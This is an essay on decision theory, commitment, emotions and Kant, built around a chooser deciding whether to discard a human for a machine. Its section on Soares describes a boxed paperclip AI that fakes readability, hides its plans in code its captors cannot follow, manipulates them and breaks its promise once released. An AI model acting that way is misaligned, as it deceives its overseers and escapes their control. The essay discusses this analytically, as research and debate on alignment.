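A binding promise makes a chooser that counts only future consequences pass over the option with the highest expected utility. For a chooser that follows functional decision theory, however, paying a driver who can read its intentions is the option with the highest expected utility. Such a chooser keeps its promise without feelings or any commitment beyond its ordinary way of deciding.

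Opponents object that once the hitchhiker is in town, he knows he has been rescued, so he is paying for something he already has. Supporters answer that a mind that reasoned this way would rarely be rescued. The disagreement is much the same as before, since Parfit could accept this answer and say it shows only how useful the decision procedure is. In the toxin puzzle, functional decision theory recommends drinking if the billionaire's test depends on whether the chooser would really drink. If the test only detects a strong feeling of resolve at midnight, the chooser should take the money and pour the toxin away.

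### What the human must be able to do

Under all these accounts, the chooser has a reason to keep its word only if it gains something by doing so. In the original choice, this means the human must have something to offer, be able to tell whether the chooser would keep its word, and act differently if it would not.

In the case of the unbuilt machine, let s be the chance that the human builds it if the chooser would pay, and t the chance that the human builds it if the chooser would cheat. A chooser that would pay expects 6 + 44s units, because the deal raises its yield from 6 to 50. A chooser that would cheat expects 6 + 74t. Being the kind that pays is better when

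s/t > 74/44, or about 1.7

This ratio plays the same role as Gauthier's p/q. If the human judges choosers fairly well, with s at 0.9 and t at 0.3, paying is worth 45.6 units and cheating 28.2. If the human can't tell them apart and tosses a coin, s and t are both 0.5, so paying is worth 28 units and cheating 43. Honesty then gains the chooser nothing, because the human is just as likely to build the machine for a cheat.

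The required ratio also depends on how much the human asks for. If the human asked for 1 unit instead of 30, the ratio would have to exceed only 74/73, or about 1.014, so even a poor judge of choosers could make such a small promise worth keeping.

A human who only receives the chooser's decision meets none of the three conditions. The machine already exists, the chooser would give up more than 6 units to keep the human's 6, and nothing the human did earlier depended on what the chooser would do now. Even a chooser that could bind itself perfectly would therefore have no reason to make a commitment to this human.

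The power to make commitments can also be bad for the human, because it makes threats believable as well as promises. Parfit defines a threat as something that would be worse for both sides if carried out. On his desert island, the man with the bomb forces the other to work for him, and the only limit is that the slave's life must remain worth living. A chooser that ordinarily wouldn't waste resources on punishing a human could make itself carry out such threats, and would then rarely have to. Parfit's remedy is to become somebody who visibly ignores threats, but choosers can do this too. A human who has visibly become willing to break the machine out of spite might deter an ordinary chooser, but not one that has made itself ignore threats.

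### Soares on paperclips and powerless humans

Soares, who helped to develop an advanced decision theory, argues that using it would not make a superintelligence kind. Some people hope it would, because minds that use the theory cooperate. His example is an AI system whose only goal is paperclips. It will cooperate with a similar mind in a single prisoner's dilemma, but only because it gets more paperclips that way. If its opponent is a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, the AI defects, because the rock will "cooperate" whatever the AI does.

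Gauthier's constrained maximiser would treat the rock better, because it cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate, and it can certainly expect that of the rock. But an agent that chose its disposition purely for gain would not spare unconditional cooperators, because it would gain nothing from them by doing so. This is a significant gap in Gauthier's argument, which doesn't justify the part of his recommended disposition that would protect trusting humans.

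Soares then considers humans who do have something to offer. Suppose they have the paperclip AI locked in a box and agree to release it in exchange for half the universe. They examine its code, don't fully understand it, and put the chance that it will keep its word at 50 per cent. Releasing it gives them a quarter of the universe in expectation, which may seem better than waiting for the next AI, so they release it. But their estimate reflected their own ignorance and gave the AI no reason to keep its word, because they would also have released a traitor that looked the same, and a traitor gets twice as many paperclips.

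For the deal to work, the humans would have to understand this particular mind well enough to release it only if it would keep its promise. The AI would gain by making itself readable to them, but Soares thinks it would gain more by only seeming readable while hiding its real plans in parts of its code that they can't follow. The humans would also have to specify what they want done with their half in terms that the AI can't satisfy with something worthless. And if several companies had similar systems, a rival AI could win release by offering less. Soares adds that people who could read an AI's mind this well could probably build one that shared their goals, and so wouldn't need the bargain. He expects that in practice the AI would manipulate its captors instead.

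His argument establishes that decision theory doesn't add kindness to a mind that has none. His conclusion that no bargain would work depends on further assumptions, which most of the replies dispute.

### Replies to Soares

One reader questions whether people who can check a promise could also build a friendly AI. Checking that code would keep an agreement might be much easier than writing such code, just as checking a puzzle's solution is easier than finding it. This seems right for puzzles in general, but it is less obvious for a mind that may be trying to fool the person checking it. Other readers doubt that humans would have to spell out what they want in detail, because a superintelligence could commit to working it out later. That would make the agreement easier to write, but the humans would still have to verify that the commitment was real.

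A stronger reply is that Soares chose an easy case by arguing about half the universe, when people who expect a bargain mostly expect a tiny share, perhaps a millionth or a trillionth. As with the human who asks for 1 unit, a smaller share requires less ability to tell honest choosers from cheats. Soares accepts that a star is easier to get than half the universe, but thinks humans still wouldn't get one. A star system is around 10⁻²⁴ of the resources the AI could obtain, so the AI would have to be extremely sure that the humans' decision hadn't depended on its honesty. He thinks it could be, because the required evidence is equivalent to about 75 coin tosses, and the AI could look back at how the humans examined it and see that they had missed the relevant code.

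The most ambitious replies propose that humans elsewhere could reward the AI for sparing humanity. In one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world constantly splits into branches. If humanity loses control of AI in this branch, it may succeed in a neighbouring one, and the survivors there could offer to make some paperclips in their own branch if the paperclip AI spares the humans in this one. The two sides couldn't communicate, so each would have to predict what the other would do, as the driver predicts what the hitchhiker will do. Defenders of this idea think the survivors would have so many resources that they could easily give up a few.

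Soares objects that an estimated 20 per cent chance of success doesn't mean humanity succeeds in 20 per cent of branches, because the outcome may already be settled almost everywhere. If success would have taken 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, the branches where it happened carry so little weight that the survivors couldn't buy back even one star. They would also have to guess which of countless strange goals the AI had, since it might want gold obelisks instead of paperclips. His main objection is that the charity would come from the survivors, while the AI would be handing over the humans in exchange for something it wanted, as it might sell scans of their brains to passing aliens.

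A related proposal is to make the AI unsure whether its world is real. Humans could promise to run many simulations of the AI later and reward it in those where it treats them well. Soares imagines them asking for half the universe and offering back 1 per cent. The AI would have the whole universe if it refused and 51 per cent if it agreed, so it refuses. Asking for less doesn't help if the humans can reward the AI only with resources it has given them, because they can never return more than they received.

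The proposal is more plausible if the simulators are humans who kept control of their own world and can use its resources to reward the AI. Greenblatt estimated that sparing people would use less than a billionth of what an AI could eventually obtain. If the AI put the chance that it was in such a simulation at one in a million, a reward worth more than a thousandth of the universe would make sparing them worthwhile. Soares replies that the AI would recognise the real world, which contains far more computing power than any simulation, and that simulators might equally reward it for being ruthless. The second objection is weaker if the simulators have publicly promised to reward kindness, provided that they would keep the promise and the AI could predict that they would.

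Another reader hopes that a sufficiently advanced decision theory would have the AI choose as if it didn't yet know which agent it was or what it valued. The AI might then favor a rule that the strong spare the weak, since it could turn out to be one of the weak. Someone else asks why an AI that already knows it wants paperclips would choose this way, when doing so would predictably give it fewer of them. Nobody in the exchange gives a reason that would appeal to a mind interested only in paperclips.

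## What emotions do in such choices

Most people who would refuse to discard the human would do so because they'd feel sorry for the human, or guilty afterwards, rather than because of a decision theory. The idea that only emotions or commitments could stop the chooser from taking the machine draws on this experience, but it conflates three claims about what emotions do.

The value claim is that emotions make a mind value people, so a mind without emotions would be indifferent to people. The commitment claim is that emotions such as guilt and anger make promises and threats believable. The decision claim is that a mind without emotions can't choose at all.

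If the value claim holds for every mind, an unfeeling chooser cares only about yield and takes the machine. If the commitment claim holds, an unfeeling chooser misses out on deals that an emotional one could make. If the decision claim holds, an unfeeling chooser never makes a choice, so it doesn't take the machine.

The psychologists Pfister and Böhm (2023) make similar distinctions in *The multiplicity of emotions*, which lists four functions of emotions in decision making: they provide information about pleasure and pain, speed up choices, direct attention to what is relevant, and commit people to morally and socially important decisions. Speeding up choices and directing attention both belong to the decision claim.

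### The price of a conscience

Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells an example from the economist Robert Frank. Two friends consider starting a restaurant, where one would cook and the other would keep the accounts. The cook could overstate what the food cost, and the accountant could falsify the books. If each cares only about money and neither can check the other, each expects the other to cheat, so they don't open the restaurant.

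Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked whether a self-interested person who could choose their own tastes would want a conscience. A blush can expose a lie at an awkward moment, but in situations that require trust, someone known to blush may get offers that a good liar doesn't.

In Frank's model, an honest person doesn't cheat a partner even when the partner could never punish it. A dishonest person always cheats in the same circumstances. His book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) uses these payoffs for a joint venture:

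| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Honest person gets | 4 | 0 |
| Cheat gets | 6 | 2 |

A conscience therefore loses its owner 2 units with either kind of partner. It can pay for itself only by attracting better partners.

Honest people must be recognisable to attract partners. Frank supposes that everybody gives off signs such as blushing, posture and tone of voice, which are partly random and partly reflect character. Honest people give stronger signs than dishonest people on average, but the two groups overlap. If anybody can also earn 2 units by working alone, an honest person who thinks a partner is honest with probability P should join the venture only if P is above 0.5, because she expects 4P units from it.

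P depends on how common honesty is as well as on the signs. Suppose 60 per cent of honest people and 20 per cent of cheats blush when they lie. If half the population is honest, a known blusher is honest with probability 0.75 and a non-blusher with probability 0.33, so honest people deal only with blushers. If four-fifths are honest, even a non-blusher is honest with probability 0.67. Honest people then accept everybody, and cheats earn 2 units more than honest people because they now get the same partners. If only a fifth are honest, a blusher is honest with probability 0.43, and honest people work alone. Honesty can still spread from this low level if some honest people give signs that no cheat gives.

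Frank's book also has a simpler version, in which people can pay to learn a partner's character. Suppose an inspection costs 1 unit and is always right. An honest person who inspects finds an honest partner and ends up with 3 units. One who doesn't inspect gets 4h units on average, where h is the share of honest people, so inspecting is worthwhile when h is below 75 per cent.

If half the population is honest, the honest inspect and get 3 each, while the cheats are left with one another and get 2, so honesty spreads. If nine-tenths are honest, nobody inspects. The honest then get 3.6 and the cheats get 5.6, so cheating spreads. The population settles at 75 per cent honest, so neither type disappears.

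If an inspection used up 1.5 units, the balance would fall to 62.5 per cent. Above 2 units, inspecting would leave an honest person worse off than a cheat among cheats, and honesty would die out. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* also concludes that a society has more cheats when character is harder to detect.

A conscience could also make the bargain over the unbuilt machine work. That bargain failed because the human expected the chooser to keep all 80 units instead of handing over 30. Suppose the chooser is an owner who would feel as bad about breaking his word as about losing 40 units. Keeping all 80 is then worth 40 to him, and handing over 30 leaves him with 50, so he hands them over. A human who knows this about him builds the machine.

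Frank's argument only requires something that changes the chooser's later choice and that others can observe. A chooser without feelings has no guilt to reveal by blushing, but readable code that it can't alter would meet both conditions. Frank's model explains why evolution might have given people a conscience, and it leaves open how other minds might make themselves trustworthy.

### How well people spot a cheat

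Frank's explanation depends on people being able to recognise honesty. He tested this with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Strangers talked for half an hour, then played a single prisoner's dilemma and predicted what each partner would do. Partners cooperated in 81 per cent of the cases where players predicted it, compared with about 74 per cent overall, and defected in 57 per cent of the cases where players predicted it, compared with 26 per cent overall.

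Later results are less encouraging. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (2013), Joseph Manson and colleagues had students talk in groups of three before an unannounced prisoner's dilemma. The students could not predict one another's choices better than chance. Among outsiders who watched recordings, only those who didn't know a game was coming came close to beating chance. Four gestures that earlier researchers had linked to cheating, including crossed arms and touching one's face, did not predict it.

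Honesty may not be an advantage even when people can predict a partner's choice. Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, found that players predicted others' behaviour better than chance, but selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect their partner to. They concluded that evolution would favour the selfish.

This result is awkward for Frank by his own standard. Frank (2005), in a reply also titled *Altruists with Green Beards*, restates his rule that economists should add a taste to their models only if they can plausibly show that it doesn't hinder people in competing for resources. Still, laboratory earnings are a fair test of his theory only if honest players can choose their partners, because in his model that choice is the only way they can make up for the gains they forgo by being honest.

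The "green beard" in these titles comes from biology, where Richard Dawkins imagined a gene that gave its carriers a green beard and made them kind to anyone else with one. A mutant with the beard but without the kindness would receive help and give none, so its descendants would take over. Critics say Frank's model avoids this problem by leaving out cheats who look honest. Its defenders answer that an emotion causes both the honest behaviour and the outward sign, such as a blush, so a mutation that removed the emotion would remove both.

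That answer works only if people can't fake the sign. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible evolutionary arms race between reading other minds and manipulating them, which could end in a standoff or in an advantage for either side. Experiments with faces fit a standoff fairly well. In a trust game where players recorded video clips for potential partners, those with convincing smiles returned more money on average. But the smiles were more convincing when players had more to gain, which suggests that effort helps make a smile convincing.

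A blush is hard to produce on purpose, but observers may trust it too much. *Does seeing someone blush make us trust them more?* reports a 2011 experiment in which 196 people played a prisoner's dilemma against a virtual opponent who cheated them in the second round. Those who then saw a photograph of her blushing entrusted her with more money than those who saw her not blushing, and thought her less likely to cheat again. Because the opponent wasn't real, the experiment can't show whether people who blush deserve that trust.

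### Hirshleifer on love, gratitude and anger

The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave a broader account in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). He distinguished affections, such as love and hatred, from passions, such as gratitude and anger, which unlike affections depend on how the other person behaves. Both can change what other people expect, and so how they act.

Suppose an owner is so fond of the human that he equally shares whatever they have. Without the machine they have 6 units, or 3 each. If the human builds it, they have 80, or 40 each. Even a human who cares nothing for the owner will build the machine, and nobody has to promise anything. Gary Becker found a similar result for families, in which a selfish child helps the household because a generous parent will share the proceeds.

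The result requires the generous person to act last. Hirshleifer made this point against Becker in 1977, using the example of King Lear. Lear gives his kingdom to his daughters before he finds out how they will treat him, so his generosity can no longer influence them. Likewise, an owner who hands over all his resources at the start has no share left to offer for a machine.

Emotions can make people respond even when responding no longer benefits them. Gratitude can make a person return a favour when nobody could force them to, and anger can make a person carry out a threat even at a loss. In Frank's example, a thief is considering stealing a man's $200 briefcase, and going to court over it would lose the man $300 in earnings. If the thief knows that the man is purely calculating and would let the theft go, he steals the briefcase. If the man is known for his temper, the thief expects him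 to go to court anyway and leaves the briefcase alone.

In the original choice, an angry human may be more likely to be kept than a calm one. A human who cared only about resources probably wouldn't break the machine in revenge, but a furious one might. If the chooser can see this before it decides, and can't lock the machine away first, the human's anger gives it a reason to keep them, even if it can't feel anger or sympathy itself.

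*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes how this theory began in the game theory of credible threats and drew on evolutionary biology before psychologists started testing it. Reed, DeScioli and Steven Pinker tested it with an ultimatum game in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014). In this game, a proposer suggests how to divide some money, and a responder either accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. Proposers saw a written demand from the responder and a film clip of the responder's face. When the responder demanded 70 per cent, proposers offered more if the face was angry than if it was neutral. The expression made no difference when the responder demanded an equal split, which was believable anyway.

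*Credible Threats* (2025) argues that communicated threats interact with people's beliefs and emotions, and can have dramatic effects where standard theory predicts none. In its experiment, anger made threats credible, but it also led people to carry out more punishments that they had to pay for. This makes it risky to rely on anger for protection. People would never have to carry out a threat that always worked, but they misjudge one another, and both sides lose when a threat fails and the punishment follows.

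Calculating before cooperating can put a partner off. In another game-theoretic model, one player can check how much she would lose by cooperating before deciding whether to do it, and the other player decides whether to continue the relationship. If cooperation occasionally requires a large sacrifice and being let down is harmful, the two can settle on an arrangement in which the first player cooperates without checking, and the second would leave if she checked. A chooser that recalculates before every act would have a problem here, but it could solve it by cutting itself off from the information, which again doesn't require a feeling.

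### Damasio's gamblers

The decision claim owes most of its appeal to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region behind the lower forehead. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a man he calls Elliot, who had this damage from a brain tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he lost his job, made disastrous business decisions and showed little emotion about any of it. In one test he listed many sensible responses to a social problem, then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

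Another of Damasio's patients spent nearly half an hour weighing two dates for his next appointment. He considered other engagements, the likely weather and much else. When Damasio suggested the second date, the patient agreed at once.

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. A somatic marker is a bodily reaction, or the brain's simulation of one, that experience has attached to a type of outcome. When a person thinks of an option that has gone badly before, the reaction returns and marks the option as bad before she has worked through its consequences. This leaves her fewer options to reason about. Without markers, she may deliberate endlessly or choose badly.

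The main test is the Iowa gambling task, which Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced in 1994. A player starts with $2,000 of play money and draws cards from four decks, without knowing that the game will end after 100 cards.

| Decks | Gain per card | Losses per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

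Healthy players usually try all four decks, prefer A and B for a while, and then move to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage tend to keep returning to A and B.

In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara and colleagues compared 10 healthy people with 6 such patients. They measured the players' sweating, a sign of emotional arousal, and regularly asked them what they thought was going on. The healthy players started sweating when they were about to draw from the bad decks, and started avoiding those decks, before they could explain what was wrong with them. Most had a hunch by about card 50, and 7 of the 10 could explain the game by about card 80. The patients never showed this anticipatory sweating. Three of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing badly.

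Later evidence has weakened the claim about unconscious guidance. Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task in 2004 with more detailed questions. They found that players who chose well could nearly always report which decks were better, and that these reports were often more accurate than the players' choices. Bechara and colleagues replied that somatic markers don't have to work unconsciously, and that conscious knowledge can't explain why some patients knew the right answer but didn't act on it.

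A simpler explanation for the patients' mistakes is that they had trouble reversing what they had learned. Decks A and B begin with a run of gains, so players first learn to prefer them and must then change their minds. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people, which suggests that reversal was the problem. Heims and colleagues (2004) tested people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that prevents many of the body's emotional reactions, and found no impairment on the task. Damasio can answer that the brain simulates the missing reactions, but that answer makes his hypothesis harder to test.

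*Sweating the Small Stuff* (Simonovic et al., 2019) pooled skin measurements from many studies of the gambling task and found only a small association between anticipatory sweating and good choices. Emotion may well contribute to human decisions of this kind, but the task is rather weak evidence that people need it to make them.

The chooser's task is also much easier than Elliot's. The chooser has two options with a number for each, and needs only to recognize that 80 is more than 6. A computer program that kept a running average for each deck would also eventually pick C and D, without any bodily warning signals. Difficult choices do require some way to ignore most of the possibilities, but chess programs do this by giving each position a numerical score and using the scores to select which lines to drop.

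### Judging harm without the usual feelings

A study of the same kind of brain damage is relevant to the value claim. Michael Koenigs and colleagues, in *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements* (2007), gave 50 scenarios to 6 patients with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain, 12 patients with damage elsewhere and 12 people without brain damage. The ventromedial patients had weak emotional responses, particularly compassion, shame and guilt, but normal intelligence.

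The three groups answered alike on scenarios with no moral content and on moral scenarios that didn't involve directly harming somebody. They differed on what the researchers called high-conflict personal dilemmas, where hurting one person with one's own hands would save several. In one, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if a baby's crying gives them away, and the only way to silence the baby is to smother it. The ventromedial patients were considerably more willing to approve of such acts.

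The patients' answers on the low-conflict dilemmas matter more for the choice between a human and a machine. In these, someone would seriously harm another person for a selfish or trivial reason, as when a teenager wants to kill her unwanted newborn. The patients rejected these acts just as the other groups did. If people valued one another only because of emotion, patients with so little compassion should have tolerated such acts more. They seem to have lost a special reluctance to harm the person in front of them while still believing that lives count, and they often wanted to save more lives.

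Ciaramelli and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in 7 patients and 12 healthy people. These groups are very small because few people have such precisely located damage. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel (2008) also objected that several of the scenarios did not clearly set the greater good against a moral rule, so approving of the harm needn't reflect a utilitarian outlook. All these results concern what patients said about imaginary cases, and Elliot could say what he ought to do but still managed his life terribly.

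A more serious complication is that most of the patients were injured as adults, after decades of ordinary feelings in which to learn that other people matter. Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both behaved badly towards other people and, unlike patients injured later, reasoned poorly about moral questions. Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) found that people with early damage were more willing to approve of selfish acts that broke moral rules or hurt others.

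A natural reading is that people need emotions to acquire concern for others but can keep much of it when the emotions fade. Two patients are too few to establish this, and early brain damage also disrupts other kinds of learning. But if this reading is right, it weakens the value claim even for humans. A chooser without feelings now might once have had them, or might have learned its values from people who did.

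### Psychopathic traits and cooperation

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes callousness, shallow feelings, manipulation and a lack of remorse. Studies of it have had mixed results, although it might seem a better test than brain damage because it starts early in life and researchers can study far more people.

Cima and colleagues, in *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care* (2010), put moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people, and found much the same pattern of judgements in all three groups. But Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic prisoners with low anxiety were more willing than other prisoners to approve of direct personal harm. A meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues (2018) found that psychopathic traits were only slightly related to moral judgement. The title of Cima's paper suggests that the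 real difference is in what people do.

Rilling and colleagues (2007) had 30 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Those with more psychopathic traits, particularly the men, cheated more often and were less likely to keep cooperating once both players had started. Brain scans suggested that cooperating took more effort for people with more of these traits, though they could still do it.

Matthew Gervais and colleagues (2013) had 105 students talk in groups of three and then play a single prisoner's dilemma with each partner. Students with more psychopathic traits cheated more, but mainly when the conversation had given them little reason to value the relationship, for example because they had little in common with the partner. This looks much like the behaviour of a chooser that cares only about yield, which would also treat partners according to how useful they were.

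People with psychopathic traits are a poor model of an unfeeling mind. They can be angry, bored or greedy, and many impulsively commit crimes that someone carefully weighing the consequences would avoid. Their feelings differ from most people's in kind as well as strength. Experiments on them can suggest what happens when concern for others is weak but other motives remain.

### A final goal without a feeling

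Even if future research confirmed all three claims for humans, it wouldn't show that every mind needs emotions for the same purposes. Birds need wings to fly, but helicopters don't. Extending the claims to all minds would require explaining why only emotions could serve those purposes.

In *Spock's Dirty Little Secret*, an essay on the website LessWrong, pjeby argues that logic can check ideas but can't supply them, because a mind looking for useful ideas must already have some notion of what "useful" means. He thinks people can define that only emotionally. He concludes that Star Trek's Mr Spock is full of hidden feelings, and that a truly emotionless being would resemble Kai, an undead assassin in another series who wants nothing and does more or less whatever people ask.

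A reader answered that the claim is either meaningless or false, depending on what "emotion" means. If an emotion is whatever makes a mind prefer one outcome to another, every chooser has emotions by definition, including one that wants only paperclips, and the thought experiment's mind with goals but no feelings is impossible. If an emotion is something felt, or a bodily reaction, the claim describes humans and perhaps other animals, but a program with a goal written into it is a counterexample.

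Neither meaning of "emotion" supports the argument for choosing the machine. Under the broad meaning, wanting 80 units is as much an emotion as wanting to protect somebody. Under the narrow meaning, a chooser without emotions can still have the human's welfare as a final goal, by giving it a large enough weight. The chooser might not be moved by the human's distress, but it would treat it as something to prevent.

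A final goal can even protect the human better than a feeling does. Rick and Loewenstein (2008), in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, point out that people often take account of emotions they don't have yet. An investor, for example, imagines how disappointed she would be if a stock fell after she bought it. When she chooses, she is only predicting that disappointment, and she can weigh it like any other consequence.

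Guilt can work in the same way. Suppose an owner expects guilt as bad as losing 90 units if he discards the human. The machine is then worth 80 − 90 = −10 to him, so he keeps the human, who yields 6. If he could buy a pill for 10 units that permanently prevents guilt, the machine would be worth 80 − 10 = 70. An owner who cares only about his own peace of mind would take the pill and discard the human.

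An owner who puts a weight of 90 on the human's survival has no use for the pill. Keeping the human is worth 96 to him, and the pill doesn't change what happens to the human. Most people's sympathy probably combines a wish to feel better with a wish for the other person to be all right, which is why few parents would take a pill to stop worrying about a child in danger instead of helping the child.

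### When feelings favour the machine

Emotions can also push the chooser towards the machine, because people become attached to machines. Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 members of the US military who used robots to dispose of bombs. Some had named their robots, and they described frustration, anger and sadness when one was destroyed, though they said this didn't affect how they used them. If an owner's fondness for a machine is worth 20 units to him, the human needs a weight above 94 instead of 74.

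A mother who loves her children may choose the machine over the human because 80 units will feed them better than 6, even if she has no feelings about the machine. The more she loves her children, the less likely she is to keep the human.

Anger at the human is worse, because it can make the chooser give up resources to do harm. Suppose the human nets 6, but the owner hates them enough to put a weight of −10 on keeping them. Keeping the human is then worth −4 to the owner, who would rather have a machine that nets nothing. A chooser with no feelings and no concern for the human would keep the human, because 6 is more than 0.

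## Whether reason alone gives grounds to value the human

So far, the chooser has been equally logical whether it puts a weight of 90, 0 or −10 on the human. But Kant thought reason itself requires valuing people. In his view, a fully rational mind would refuse to treat a person as a mere source of resources, whatever else it wanted and even if it felt no fondness for the person.

### Price and dignity

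Kant (1785), in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, distinguishes two kinds of command. A hypothetical imperative applies only to someone who wants a particular end. For example, "keep the machine" applies to a chooser that wants more resources. A categorical imperative applies to every rational being, whatever it wants. Kant's example is the command not to lie, which he thinks binds all rational beings, not only humans. If such commands exist, they apply to the chooser even if it is an AI system.

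Kant's argument for valuing people starts with the worth of ordinary goods. Eighty units of electricity are worth something only because the chooser, or someone else, has a use for them. A categorical imperative, which is a command that holds for everybody, can't rest on such goods, because different beings want different things. It needs something that has worth in itself. Kant claims that every rational being has such worth, because each necessarily regards its own existence as an end and has the same grounds for doing so as every other. He concludes that one must always treat people as ends and never merely as means. The word "merely" leaves room for employment. An owner who pays somebody to do repairs is using them, but can still respect that they have purposes of their own.

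*Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, a 2023 paper on fairness in AI, quotes Kant's description of this worth as "exalted above all price". A thing has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent. The formula U = R + wH gives the human a price in this sense, because a chooser with a weight of 74 would accept 74 units in exchange for the human. A larger weight would only raise the price. A Kantian chooser would rule out discarding a person for a higher yield before comparing any numbers. This conflicts with the second premise, that the chooser takes the option with the highest expected utility.

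Critics often reject the step from one's own worth to everybody's. A chooser could accept that its existence matters to it and that the human's existence matters to the human, yet see no reason to care about the human's existence. Kant also admits, at this stage of the book, that he has described a categorical imperative without proving that there is one. His later proof relies on the idea that a rational being must think of itself as free when it acts. The chooser in the story has goals that its reasoning never revises, so a Kantian could reply that it calculates very well but is not fully rational.

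### Rules that everyone could follow

Kant has another test, which doesn't mention anybody's worth. A person should act only on a principle that she could will everybody to follow. His example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he can't. If everyone in difficulty made such promises, nobody would believe them, and the promise would no longer get him the loan.

The chooser that promised the human 30 units for building the machine, but meant to keep all 80, would fail Kant's test. Gauthier's argument gave it a reason to keep its word only if the human had some ability to detect cheating, whereas Kant's test forbids cheating even if the human would never find out.

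The test protects the human less well when the human has nothing to bargain with. Kant considers a prosperous man who doesn't steal from anybody but sees no reason to help people in distress. Kant concedes that the human race could survive if everyone behaved like this, but argues that the man can't consistently will it, because he may one day need help himself. This argument is weak against a chooser powerful enough never to need anybody, since it could will a world without help and lose nothing. The case for valuing the human therefore has to rest mostly on the claim that people are ends in themselves.

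### The man without sympathy

Kant argues that people don't need emotions to treat one another well. He describes a man whose grief has left him without sympathy for others, but who still helps them because it is his duty. Kant then imagines a man who is cold by temperament. He thinks this man's help has a moral worth that a naturally kind person's help lacks.

The cold man would help even if nobody knew and it never benefited him, so he isn't keeping a commitment of the kind Gauthier and Frank described either. Their honest partner gains from being trustworthy, like Kant's shopkeeper, who charges children the same price as everyone else because a fair reputation is good for business. Kant says the shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty but not from duty.

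Kant anticipates the objection that the man must at least feel respect for the moral law. He accepts that respect is a feeling, but says that reason produces it when someone recognises the law, so it need not exist beforehand. Hume would ask how merely recognising a law could move anybody. He could also say that the cold man has a calm passion for doing what is right. The example can't settle the disagreement, because Kant stipulates the man's motive, but it does describe a coherent possibility. A machine that concludes it has a duty will act on that conclusion only if it is designed so that its conclusions about duty influence what it does.

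Even a chooser with that influence might not do much for the human. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a 2023 paper, points out that Kantian AI systems would have to avoid lying to people or killing them, but wouldn't necessarily care whether they flourished. This leaves out the duty to help people, which *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* includes in its summary of Kant. But that duty allows some choice about when and whom to help, so a human the chooser merely stops feeding has a weaker claim than one it would have to kill.

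### Korsgaard's argument about means and ends

The thought experiment assumes that logic at least directs the chooser to take the best means to its goals. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that no principle requires a mind to take the means to its ends unless other principles direct it to adopt certain ends. Suppose the chooser wants resources and knows that the machine yields more. These are two facts, and Hume warned against deriving an "ought" from an "is". Korsgaard thinks the chooser *ought* to take the machine only if there is also a reason to pursue the resources.

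A related argument starts from the principle "take the means to your ends." It applies equally to a chooser that wants electricity and one that wants paperclips, so its authority doesn't seem to come from any particular want. Somebody who accepts it already accepts one command of reason that doesn't depend on desire, and it is then hard to say why there couldn't be others, such as a command to respect people.

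Stephen Finlay defends the Humean side in *Against All Reason?* by denying that there is any such command. He says a genuine norm of this kind must be one that people can violate and can reasonably be expected to follow. No version he examines meets both conditions. For example, nobody could violate a rule to pursue whatever she is most strongly moved to pursue, because whatever she did would comply. People could violate a rule to pursue everything they had ever decided on, but it would be unreasonable to expect them to follow it after changing their minds. Another reply, in *Do Hypothetical Imperatives Require Categorical Imperatives?* (2010), keeps the norm but denies that it requires a categorical imperative.

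Even if Korsgaard's argument succeeded, it would establish only that reason requires some ends. She needs Kant's further argument to show that the human's welfare is one of them. Her argument also wouldn't change the outcome, because the chooser would still keep the machine even if she denied that its choice was fully rational.

### Pearce and Yudkowsky on understanding pain

In a more recent argument, David Pearce, a philosopher who campaigns for the abolition of suffering, tries to derive concern for others from knowledge. He was commenting on LessWrong's "Decision Theory FAQ", which illustrates rational choice with a woman called Jane choosing a hamburger. Pearce objected that Jane isn't rational, because she ignores the cow's much stronger preference not to have its throat cut.

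Pearce (2014) argues in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?*, a collection of his posts, that people favour their own preferences because of an illusion of perspective. Each person experiences the world as if she were at its centre, a false view that helped our ancestors pass on their genes. He thinks a rational mind would correct for this bias and weigh every preference by its strength, regardless of whose it was. He compares two slave owners, Jane and Jill, who both know that their slaves want freedom more than the owners want comfort. Jill frees her slaves, but Jane keeps hers because she can feel only her own preference. Pearce thinks Jane makes the same mistake as somebody who raids her pension savings because she can't yet feel what it will be like to be poor and old.

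The pension comparison works against a person who cares about her future and dismisses other people's preferences only because she can't feel them. The chooser, however, ignores the human's preferences because they aren't part of its goals. It may care about its own future self only as something that will keep collecting resources.

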